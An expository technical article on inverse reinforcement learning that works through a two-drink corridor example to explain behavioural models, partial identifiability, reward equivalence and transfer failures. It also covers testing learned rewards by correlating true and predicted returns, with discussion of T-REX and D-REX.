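# Testing whether inverse reinforcement learning has recovered the reward function

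## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, the observer infers the reward function from the behaviour. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the machine-learning version in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

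Researchers have since used IRL to study animals, predict where taxis will go and fly helicopters. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the helicopter work as an early success. A team inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

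Good flying and good routes don't prove that the inferred reward is the one the pilot or the drivers were pursuing. A very small example shows why.

### A corridor with two drinks

A gridworld has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, with a tea machine in cell 1 and a coffee machine in cell 4. An agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 10, entering cell 1 gives 4, and every other step gives 0. The episode ends when the agent reaches either machine.

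This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual setting for IRL. An MDP has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (left and right), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a starting distribution, a reward function R(s, a, s') that depends on the state, action and next state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

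A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coffee earns nothing on its first step and 10 on its second, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that turns left for tea earns 4 on its first step, for a return of 4. The expected return J(π) is the average return over the trajectories that the policy π produces. Nothing in the corridor is random, so J is 9 for the policy "always right" and 4 for "always left". An optimal policy has the highest possible J, so here it walks right.

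The behavioural models below also use the optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In cell 2 it is 9 for right and 4 for left. In cell 3 it is 10 for right and 8.1 for left, because an agent that moves left can still go back for the coffee, and only the delay reduces its return.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. For "always right" it is 1 for stepping right in cell 2, 0.9 for stepping right in cell 3, and zero elsewhere. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that step and adding the results gives J, so expected return is linear in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives this linearity as one reason why occupancy measures are sometimes useful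 in proofs.

### Three models of how reward becomes behaviour

Now suppose an observer watches the agent day after day but can't see the numbers 10 and 4. The observer wants to find a reward function as close as possible to the hidden one. With enough recorded trajectories, the observer can work out the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Inferring the reward from the policy also requires an assumption about how the policy follows from the reward, called the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate call three behavioural models standard.

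Under optimality, the agent takes only the best actions:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max over a' of Q*(s, a')

From watching the agent walk right, we can infer only that tea is worth at most 0.9 times as much as coffee. If coffee is worth 10, tea could be worth 8.9, 4 or −1000. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

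π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s, a'))

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 1, the agent steps right 99.3% of the time in cell 2, where a mistake lowers the return by 5, and 87.0% of the time in cell 3, where a mistake lowers it by 1.9.

Maximum causal entropy (MCE) builds the randomness into the objective itself. The agent maximises

J_MCE(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

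where H is the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state (largest when all actions are equally likely) and α is a weight. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-function in place of Q*:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_a' exp(Q_soft(s', a') / α) ]

An MCE agent accounts for its own future randomness when it computes its values, while a Boltzmann agent computes them as if it would act optimally from the next step on.

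| Behavioural model | Steps right in cell 2 | Steps right in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann rationality, β = 1 | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 1 | 99.4% | 85.4% |

In cell 3 the MCE agent turns back slightly more often than the Boltzmann agent, because turning back leaves it more choices to randomise over, and those have some value under its objective. The entropy term is useful in practice because it gives any set of demonstrations some probability under the model, so an algorithm can treat a person's lapses as random errors (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Economists derive the same formulas by assuming that the agent always chooses its best option but feels shocks to its preferences that the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that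 with suitably scaled shocks, no record of states and actions can distinguish this model from the entropy one.

The noisy models let the observer learn much more than optimality does. Suppose the agent is a Boltzmann agent with β = 1, and let c and t be the unknown values of coffee and tea. The log-odds of stepping right are 0.19c in cell 3 and 0.9c − t in cell 2. The observed frequencies give log-odds of 1.9 and 5, so c = 10 and t = 4, which are the true values. But the observer had to know β (doubling it and halving both rewards gives identical behaviour) and had to assume that the agent gets reward only from the drinks. If the agent might also enjoy walking, or dislike cell 3, two frequencies are too few to determine the rewards.

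Practical algorithms guess a reward, compute the policy that the behavioural model predicts from it, compare that policy with the data, adjust the guess and repeat. MCE methods often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as "drank coffee" and "drank tea". Each adjustment then raises the weight of any feature whose discounted count is higher for the expert than for the predicted policy, and lowers the weight of any feature whose count is lower, until the counts match.

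### Copying the expert and knowing what the expert wants

People use IRL for imitation and for preference learning. In imitation, the user wants a machine that performs the task as well as the expert, so any reward that trains such a machine will do. In preference learning, the user wants to know what the observed agent wants, perhaps to help it or to predict its behaviour in a new setting, so the reward has to be correct.

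*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is an unknown weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs about as well as the expert under that reward, but it may never recover the reward itself. In the corridor, an optimal expert collects a discounted 0.9 of coffee and 0 of tea. Any policy with the same counts earns 0.9 times the weight on coffee plus zero times the weight on tea, which is what the expert earns whatever the weights are, so matching the expert doesn't require knowing the weight on tea.

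If a wall is added between cells 3 and 4, an agent that values tea at 4 turns round and takes the tea, while an agent that values it at −5 keeps moving between cells 2 and 3 forever. Before the wall was added, an observer who assumed optimality could not tell the two agents apart. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, in which a program copies the expert's moves. Such a program walks up to the wall and keeps trying to move through it.

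The difficulty remains when the expert is noisy. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, log π(a | s), is a trivial reward that fits any such expert perfectly. For the MCE agent above, this reward is −0.006 for stepping right in cell 2 and −5.15 for stepping left, then −0.16 and −1.92 for the same moves in cell 3. An MCE agent trained on those four numbers reproduces the expert exactly, yet they only penalise moves the expert seldom made and contain no information about drinks. With the wall in place, an agent that maximises this reward also ends up pushing against the wall forever, because its total reward for doing so is about −1.4, compared with −5.15 for fetching the tea.

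Rawat and Rust report an experiment that shows the same gap. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with GAIL, an imitation method whose internal reward depends on the dynamics of the training environment. The ant failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. With a reward from their own method, which was designed to remove that dependence, the ant developed a new crawling gait.

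Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined how a learned reward function worked. In their gridworld, a goal block appears in one of two corners and the agent earns 1 for covering it. They fitted a neural network directly to the true reward values, which is an easier task than IRL. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This matched the true reward on the training data, because an agent standing on the block hides it. Policies trained on the true reward and on the learned one earned almost identical true returns, even after they added a second goal. But they also described a world where the learned reward would fail. If it contained an object that deletes every goal block, the agent would head for that object and earn no true reward.

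### Where an error can come from

If an agent trained on an inferred reward behaves badly, the cause may be the data, the behavioural model or the training. A test that can't distinguish between these causes gives little guidance on what to fix.

Several reward functions may fit the data, and the algorithm may have chosen a wrong one. This problem is called partial identifiability, and collecting more of the same data doesn't fix it. Cao and colleagues proved that even when an observer knows an entropy-regularised agent's policy exactly, the reward still has one free number for each state. Some of the remaining differences between rewards are harmless because they never change the ranking of policies. Others change the best policy, but Gleave and Toyer observe that this may happen only in states the expert never visited.

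A wrong behavioural model is a separate problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, put it formally. The agent turns its true reward R* into behaviour by some process g, while the algorithm assumes a process f and settles on a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified, and R_h can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. Say that coffee is worth 10 and tea 6, but the agent discounts at 0.5 a step. Coffee two steps away is then worth only 5 to it, so it turns left. An observer who assumes optimality and a discount rate of 0.9 will conclude that tea is worth at least 9. (The same paper proves that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.)

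Real people also depart from the standard models in more ordinary ways. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that an inferred preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport. Some people are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose average shortfall from the best action falls to zero over time. It proves that an observer can learn the best action from such a learner, but no algorithm can guarantee that the observer's error about the reward values will shrink to zero.

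An agent can also perform badly because its training failed, even if the learned reward is correct. An agent trained on the correct values, 10 for coffee and 4 for tea, may find the tea early, stop exploring and score 4. Another agent, trained competently on a reward that wrongly puts tea at −5, walks to the coffee and scores 9. Judging the two rewards by those scores would mean picking the wrong one. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to the usual practice of training a policy on the learned reward and observing its behaviour, since a bad result alone doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the optimisation failed.

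### Benchmarks and real use

How much of this a tester can sort out depends on whether they have the true reward. On a benchmark, the researcher writes a reward function, generates demonstrations from it, runs the IRL algorithm without giving it the reward, and compares the result with the true reward. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring how much value, by the true reward, the learned policy loses relative to the expert's, and they note that needing the true reward confines this measure to the development stage. Outside benchmarks there is usually no true reward to compare with, and Michaud and colleagues observe that reward learning is useful precisely when nobody can write the reward down.

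A benchmark can also be easier than real use if its demonstrator is a simulated agent that follows exactly the behavioural model the algorithm assumes. Misspecification cannot arise in that case, so a good score does not show how well the algorithm handles it. According to Orsini and colleagues (2021), whom Skalse and Abate cite, human data differ measurably from data simulated with the standard models.

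## What it means to have recovered the reward

An inferred reward doesn't need to have the same values as the true one. If coffee is worth 10 to the corridor agent and tea is worth 4, inferring 20 and 8 is just as good, because it doubles every policy's return and so doesn't change how the policies rank. Before testing a learned reward, we therefore have to decide which differences count as errors, and that depends on what we want to use the reward for.

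### Three standards

The weakest useful standard is that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. This is enough for a user who will train an optimal agent on the learned reward in the same environment the demonstrations came from.

A stricter standard is that the learned reward ranks all policies by expected return exactly as the true reward does, which is called having the same policy ordering. In practice, training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest that it may then be prudent to preserve the whole ordering.

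The strictest standard requires the recovered reward to rank policies in the same order as the true reward in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities and discount rate. Someone who wants to predict what the agent will do after a wall is added needs the recovered reward to meet this standard, at least in the environments they care about.

The corridor example shows how the three differ. The table gives the returns, with γ = 0.9, of three policies that start in cell 2: walking to the coffee, walking to the tea, and pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever. The last column shows what an optimal agent does once there is a wall between cells 3 and 4.

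| Reward function | Coffee | Tea | Pacing | Best behaviour with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (coffee 10, tea 4) | 9 | 4 | 0 | Fetches the tea |
| Tea wrongly at −5 | 9 | −5 | 0 | Stays away from the tea |
| log π of the MCE expert | −0.15 | −5.15 | −9.15 | Pushes against the wall |
| True reward × 100 | 900 | 400 | 0 | Fetches the tea |

Assigning tea a reward of −5 still makes "right" the best action in both cells, so the optimal policy is correct. But pacing now ranks above fetching tea, which reverses their order under the true reward.

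The third row is Rawat and Rust's trivial reward. It ranks every policy in the original corridor correctly, including these three, and gets the gaps between the three right. It fails only when the wall is added. The true reward times 100 meets all three standards.

### Changes that leave the ordering alone

Positive scaling multiplies a reward by a positive constant. This multiplies every expected return by the same constant, so their order does not change.

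Potential shaping is less obvious. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. The agent collects the (discounted) potential of each state as it enters and pays it back as it leaves. Along a trajectory of T steps, nearly all of these extras cancel:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

= [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1})]

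= γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Over an endless trajectory, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. In an episode that ends, the convention is to give the final state a potential of 0. Either way, only −Φ(s_0) is left. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount rate.

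This explains the trivial reward in the table. For an MCE agent with α = 1, log π(a | s) equals the true reward plus γV(s') − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a)) is the agent's soft value for the state, so it is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. V is 9.15 in cell 2, so each return in the third row is the true return minus 9.15.

The conditions for this cancellation are easy to break. If a researcher cuts all recordings off after T steps, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, and shaping then changes how recordings that stop in different places compare. The term −Φ(s_0) does the same for recordings that start in different places. Adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential in a task that never ends, but not in the corridor, where episodes end. Adding 2 to every reward there makes walking to the coffee return 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 and pacing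 forever return 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy is to never reach the coffee.

S'-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced, moves reward among the possible next states of an action without changing its average. To see it at work, make the floor slippery. A step right from cell 3 now reaches the coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 3. The true reward pays 10 for arriving and 0 for slipping, which averages 8. A second reward that pays 0 for arriving and 40 for slipping also averages 8, so every policy has the same expected return under both. (Single trajectories look very different, because under the second reward an agent that slips a lot scores well.)

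The definition also allows any change to the reward for transitions with zero probability. In the dry corridor, a step right from cell 3 never leaves the agent in cell 3. A learned reward could assign a million to that transition, and this would have no effect until the wall was added and made the transition possible.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given transition function and discount rate, two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

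The idea behind the result is geometric. A policy's expected return is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward. The discounted traffic into each state must balance the traffic out of it, so all occupancy measures lie in a flat slice of a larger space. Any part of the reward perpendicular to that slice adds the same amount to every policy's return, and these parts are exactly what shaping and S'-redistribution can change. The rest of the reward is a vector parallel to the slice. Two such vectors rank all policies the same way only if they point in the same direction, so they can differ only by positive scaling.

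Many more changes preserve just the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate's condition is that for the new reward R_2 there must be some function ψ of the state with

E[ R_2(s, a, S') + γψ(S') ] ≤ ψ(s)

and with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Put less formally, choose any new value for each state, pay the best actions just enough to achieve it, and pay the other actions anything less. "Anything less" is why tea can drop from 4 to −5, or to −1000.

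### Why plain numerical distance misleads

The L2 distance between a learned reward and the true one (the length of their entry-by-entry difference) is not a reliable measure of whether the reward has been recovered. The corridor has four possible steps, with true rewards 10, 4, 0 and 0, so the true reward R has length √116, or about 10.8. The distance from R to 100R is about 1,066, although the two are equivalent in every environment. The distance from 0.001R to −0.001R is about 0.02, although the second reverses the whole ordering.

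Rescaling both rewards to the same length first would fix those two cases, but not shaping. For example, the toll reward is R shaped with a potential of −10 in cell 3 and 0 in the other cells. It gives −9 for stepping from cell 2 into cell 3, 10 for stepping back, and 20 for entering the coffee cell. The toll reward has the same policy ordering as R but is 16.8 away from it. A reward that raises tea from 4 to 9.5 is only 5.5 away from R, yet it sends the agent to the wrong machine.

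For these reasons, Skalse and Abate object to an earlier analysis by Hong and colleagues (2023), which measured errors in inferred rewards by L2 distance. Better measures, such as their STARC distance, remove all three harmless changes before comparing rewards.

### What one environment can reveal

Skalse and colleagues define partial identifiability precisely. In their definition, f(R) is everything an observer would see, given unlimited data, from an agent with reward R, and g(R) is whatever the user wants to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies. The data are sufficient if g(R_1) = g(R_2) whenever f(R_1) = f(R_2). If they aren't sufficient, a better algorithm won't help, because two rewards that require different answers produce identical data. Any ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing the Q-function also remains after observing a policy computed from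 it.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy and an MCE policy each determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. Both of these noisy-expert models therefore meet the policy-ordering standard, provided that the expert follows the assumed model and the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned.

For MCE agents, Cao and colleagues write down every compatible reward that depends on state and action only:

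f(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) v(s')

Here T gives the transition probabilities and v is any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, with v as its soft value function, and v = 0 gives the trivial reward. Counting unknowns also shows that the policy does not determine v. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. In the corridor there are four unknown rewards and the policy supplies two numbers, which leaves v free in cells 2 and 3.

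An optimal expert reveals much less. Seeing every optimal action in every state would determine only which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate show that this does not determine the full ordering of policies in general, except in an environment with one state and two actions. Real demonstrations may not include every optimal action. If tea is worth 9, both directions from cell 2 return 9, but an observer who only sees the agent go right cannot tell that left is just as good.

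A learned reward can also fit the observed behavior but imply the wrong choice in states the agent never visits. An optimal agent that starts in cell 3 walks straight to the coffee and never visits cell 2. A learned reward could assign tea a reward of 11 and still fit this behavior, because going back for the tea from cell 3 would return only 9.9. From cell 2, though, tea is the best choice under that learned reward, while coffee is the best choice under the true reward.

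### Why the answer may not travel

None of the three behavioural models guarantees the correct ordering, or even the correct optimal policies, in a changed environment. On the slippery floor, a small change is enough to produce the wrong policy. If the chance of slipping is halved to 0.1, heading for the coffee from cell 2 returns 8.90 under the true reward. Under the reward that gives 40 for slipping, it returns 3.96, just less than the 4 for tea, so an agent trained on that reward turns left towards the tea.

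Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, and the corridor shows why it holds. For any number L, suppose the reward is 2L − 8 for arriving and 72 − 8L for slipping. On the original floor the average reward is always 8, so it fits the expert perfectly. On the less slippery floor the average is L, which can be any number. Their theorem extends this construction to every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. Skalse and Abate add that if the two transition functions differ at all, the rewards that fit the expert can be as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows.

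Changing the discount rate causes the same problem when the recovered reward differs from the true one by shaping. At γ = 0.9, the toll reward and the true reward agree on every comparison. At γ = 0.5, an agent should still prefer coffee, since its true value is 5 and tea's is 4, but the toll reward lowers coffee's value to −9 + 0.5 × 20 = 1. At γ = 0.99, the toll reward makes pacing back and forth worth about 45, compared with 10.8 for coffee, so an agent trained on it would never drink anything. A larger toll would cause the same errors with a smaller change in γ.

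These theorems concern the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, but an algorithm outputs only one of the rewards that fit, so the result may be better in practice. A designer who favours simple rewards may well get a sensible one, though the demonstrations don't guarantee it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S'-redistribution can't change it. But that restriction helps only if the true reward has the same form, and the corridor agent's reward depends on where it arrives.

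### Data that narrow the answer

If one environment leaves v free, we can try to determine v by watching the agent in a second one. Cao and colleagues consider two MCE agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount rates or transition probabilities. If the two problems differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to an added constant.

"Different enough" has a precise meaning. Suppose two functions w and w̃ of the state satisfy

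w(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s' T̃(s' | s, a) w̃(s')

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second problem. The pair of problems qualifies if this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. The condition rules out any shaping that could hide in both problems at once. It fails if all the actions in each state lead to the same places, since the agent then never has to trade a reward now against a better position later.

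In the corridor, a second discount rate is enough to distinguish the toll reward from the true reward. At γ = 0.9, an MCE agent with α = 1 has a 99.4% chance of stepping right from cell 2 under either reward. At γ = 0.5, the chance is 73% under the true reward and 5% under the toll reward.

With limited data, the two problems should also differ substantially. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the recovered reward depends on how well conditioned these linear equations are, meaning how much they magnify errors in the estimated policies. With discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5, an error in the estimated log-odds for cell 2 produces an error 2.5 times as large in the inferred value of cell 3. With rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the resulting error is 100 times as large.

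Changing the transitions can also violate an assumption of the theorem, which requires both agents to have the same reward for each state and action. A step right from cell 3 earns an average reward of 8 on the slippery floor and 9 on the less slippery one, so no single table of state-action rewards fits both floors, even though the agent's goal is the same.

A fixed time limit can also make the reward identifiable. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study agents that maximise reward plus entropy over a fixed number of steps in deterministic environments. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its return, so with enough data the observer can work out the returns of all trajectories from a given start, up to a constant. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability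 means recovering the reward of every state-action pair up to a constant.

Getting from weak to strong depends on which trajectories are possible. Suppose an agent in a corridor must move to a neighbouring cell at every step, turning round at each end, so that it always alternates between odd and even cells. If we add 1 to the reward in every even cell and subtract 1/γ in every odd cell, all trajectories of the same length from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so no behaviour can reveal the change. If the agent can also stand still, it no longer has to alternate. These trajectories can then gain or lose different amounts, so behaviour can reveal the change.

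Kim and colleagues prove that this is the general rule when the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. With a long enough horizon, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. If every state-action pair is reachable in exactly T_0 steps, a horizon of 2T_0 is long enough. A fast algorithm can check the loop condition before anyone collects data. They advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to build the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

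A deadline helps distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it because of the term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the telescoping sum. Over an infinite horizon this term vanishes, and shaping doesn't affect behavior. With a fixed last step the term remains, so an agent with a shaped reward behaves differently near the end, depending on the value of Φ at the state where it would finish.

Deterministic transitions matter too. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent's actions have no effect on the next state, which is random. An agent that prefers one state then behaves just like an agent that is indifferent to all of them. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments where the agent has enough distinct actions to influence the next state, as long as the observer knows the reward for the final state. They also find conditions for recovering rewards that depend only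 on the state, the form that adversarial IRL methods rely on. The alternating corridor fails these conditions as well, and allowing the agent to stand still fixes this too.

Economists usually add an assumption instead of another environment. Kang explains that if the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state, the expert's policy determines the rewards of all the others. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the known action is replacing the engine, whose price is on record. The observer in the corridor similarly assumed that walking has zero reward, so two log-odds were enough to recover the rewards of 10 and 4.

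Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, which is true in a single environment. But if an agent's real reward were the toll reward, an observer who assumed that walking is free would still infer rewards of 10 and 4, and would then expect the agent to choose coffee at γ = 0.5 even though it wants tea.

Asking people for judgements removes some of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between pieces of trajectory, of any length, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the judges make mistakes at the rate the Boltzmann formula predicts. Flawless judges would reveal less, because their answers show only which piece is better, while error rates also show by how much. The result depends heavily on that exact pattern of mistakes, and it still doesn't determine the rewards of impossible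 transitions.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 accepts the ambiguity and looks for a good way to work with it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same family of compatible rewards, with its free function of the state, and allow continuous states. They select one member by least squares, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them, and bound the error of an estimate made from a finite record. They say explicitly that this choice doesn't remove the ambiguity. More data bring the estimate closer to the selected reward, which needn't be the expert's.

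Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results from finite to general state and action spaces. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This holds even if no reward of that form explains the expert's behavior, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights, since there may be no true ones. They scale the error in each direction by how sharply the fit worsens along it, so an error that doesn't affect the fit counts as zero, however much it would matter elsewhere.

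A user who has to act in a new environment and can't get more data needs a decision rule. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing rules into three kinds: use any compatible reward, guard against the worst compatible reward, or do well on average across the compatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli favour the third. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the policy that does best on average is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or centroid, and they derive a formula for the centroid under each of the three behavioural models.

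Averaging over rewards requires a prior. They show that the popular choice, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive. Their own priors avoid that bias, but the average reward, or centroid, can still be wrong about a particular agent. Suppose an optimal agent walks to a coffee worth 10, and the observer considers every value of tea from −10 to 9 equally likely (a cruder prior than theirs). The average value of tea is then −0.5. Once the wall blocks the coffee, a machine acting on that average leaves the tea alone, even if the agent it is meant to serve likes tea.

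## Comparing true and predicted returns

On a benchmark, the researcher has both the true reward and the learned one, so they can score the same behaviour with each and see whether the scores agree. The test takes four steps:

1. Collect trajectories, ideally ranging from very bad to very good.
2. Along each trajectory, add up the discounted true rewards to get its true return, and the discounted learned rewards to get its predicted return.
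3. Plot the predicted returns against the true ones, with one point per trajectory.
4. Compute how strongly the two are correlated.

Suppose an IRL algorithm has learned the right value for coffee in the corridor, 10, but puts tea at −5 instead of 4. Four walks from cell 2, with γ = 0.9, give these returns:

| Walk | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the coffee | 9 | 9 |
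| To cell 3, back to cell 2, then to the coffee | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Straight to the tea | 4 | −5 |
| To cell 3, back to cell 2, then to the tea | 3.24 | −4.05 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x for the true returns, y for the predicted ones and bars for averages, it is

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

which is 0.97 here. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to the ranks of the returns. It is 0.80, because the learned reward puts the two tea walks in the wrong order.

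Pearson's coefficient is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the learned reward or on any constant added to every return. It also changes little when the learned reward misorders trajectories with similar returns. In the table, the swap barely lowers the coefficient because the gap between the coffee walks and the tea walks is so large.

Spearman's coefficient ignores the size of the gaps between returns, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the predicted returns were 5 for the direct coffee walk, 4.9 for the direct tea walk and 0 for the slow tea walk. The ranks are right, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. Under the true reward, an even gamble between the direct coffee walk and the slow tea walk averages 6.12, which beats the guaranteed 4 from the direct tea walk. Under the learned reward, the gamble averages 2.5, so an agent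 would prefer the direct tea walk's guaranteed 4.9.

Adding a constant to every step's reward changes neither coefficient if all the trajectories have the same length. But in the corridor, such a constant can make the agent walk back and forth forever.

### T-REX and D-REX

Gleave and colleagues, who call this test episode return correlation, based it on scatter plots in earlier work. Some of those plots come from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and training adjusts it to predict which of two trajectories ranks higher:

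P(trajectory j ranks above trajectory i) = exp(G_j) / (exp(G_i) + exp(G_j))

where G is the sum of the network's rewards along the trajectory. Since this trains the network to put returns in the right order, some agreement on the demonstrations is built in. The more informative points on the plots are trajectories the network never saw, including some much better than any demonstration.

In one set of experiments, the demonstrations came from simulated robots at early stages of training and were ranked by their true returns. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg, the predicted returns kept rising with the true returns well beyond the best demonstration. New agents trained on the learned rewards also did better than the demonstrators. Using only the nine worst trajectories, the HalfCheetah agent learned to travel 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration.

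The correlation between true and predicted returns was weaker for the four-legged Ant. It was plotted for a reward learned from the 12 worst trajectories, and the agent trained on that reward travelled 4.9 units, farther than the 1.6 of its best demonstration. Brown and colleagues link the weaker correlation to the failure of another agent, which travelled 7.3 units when its best demonstration had travelled 54.6. That agent was trained on a different reward, learned from 40 trajectories.

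They also tested eight Atari games. In five of them the predicted returns extrapolated accurately, and the trained agents beat the best demonstration in all five. The correlation was weaker in the other three:

| Game | Best demonstration | Agent trained on the T-REX reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |

Predicted returns matched true returns poorly in both Pong, which had the worst result of the eight games, and Q\*bert, which had the most striking one. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that nobody clearly won or lost. In Q\*bert, the agent found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. Brown and colleagues judged the plots of predicted against true returns by eye and gave no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how poor the match was.

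T-REX needs ranked trajectories, which ordinary IRL does not have. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that generates the ranking automatically. D-REX trains a program to copy the demonstrator, then runs the copy with different probabilities of taking random actions. It ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level, on the assumption that more randomness means worse behaviour, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The paper's plots compare true and predicted returns for the demonstrations, 100 noisy trajectories and a held-out set from better-trained agents. The correlation is fairly strong in most tasks, although the algorithm had no access to true returns.

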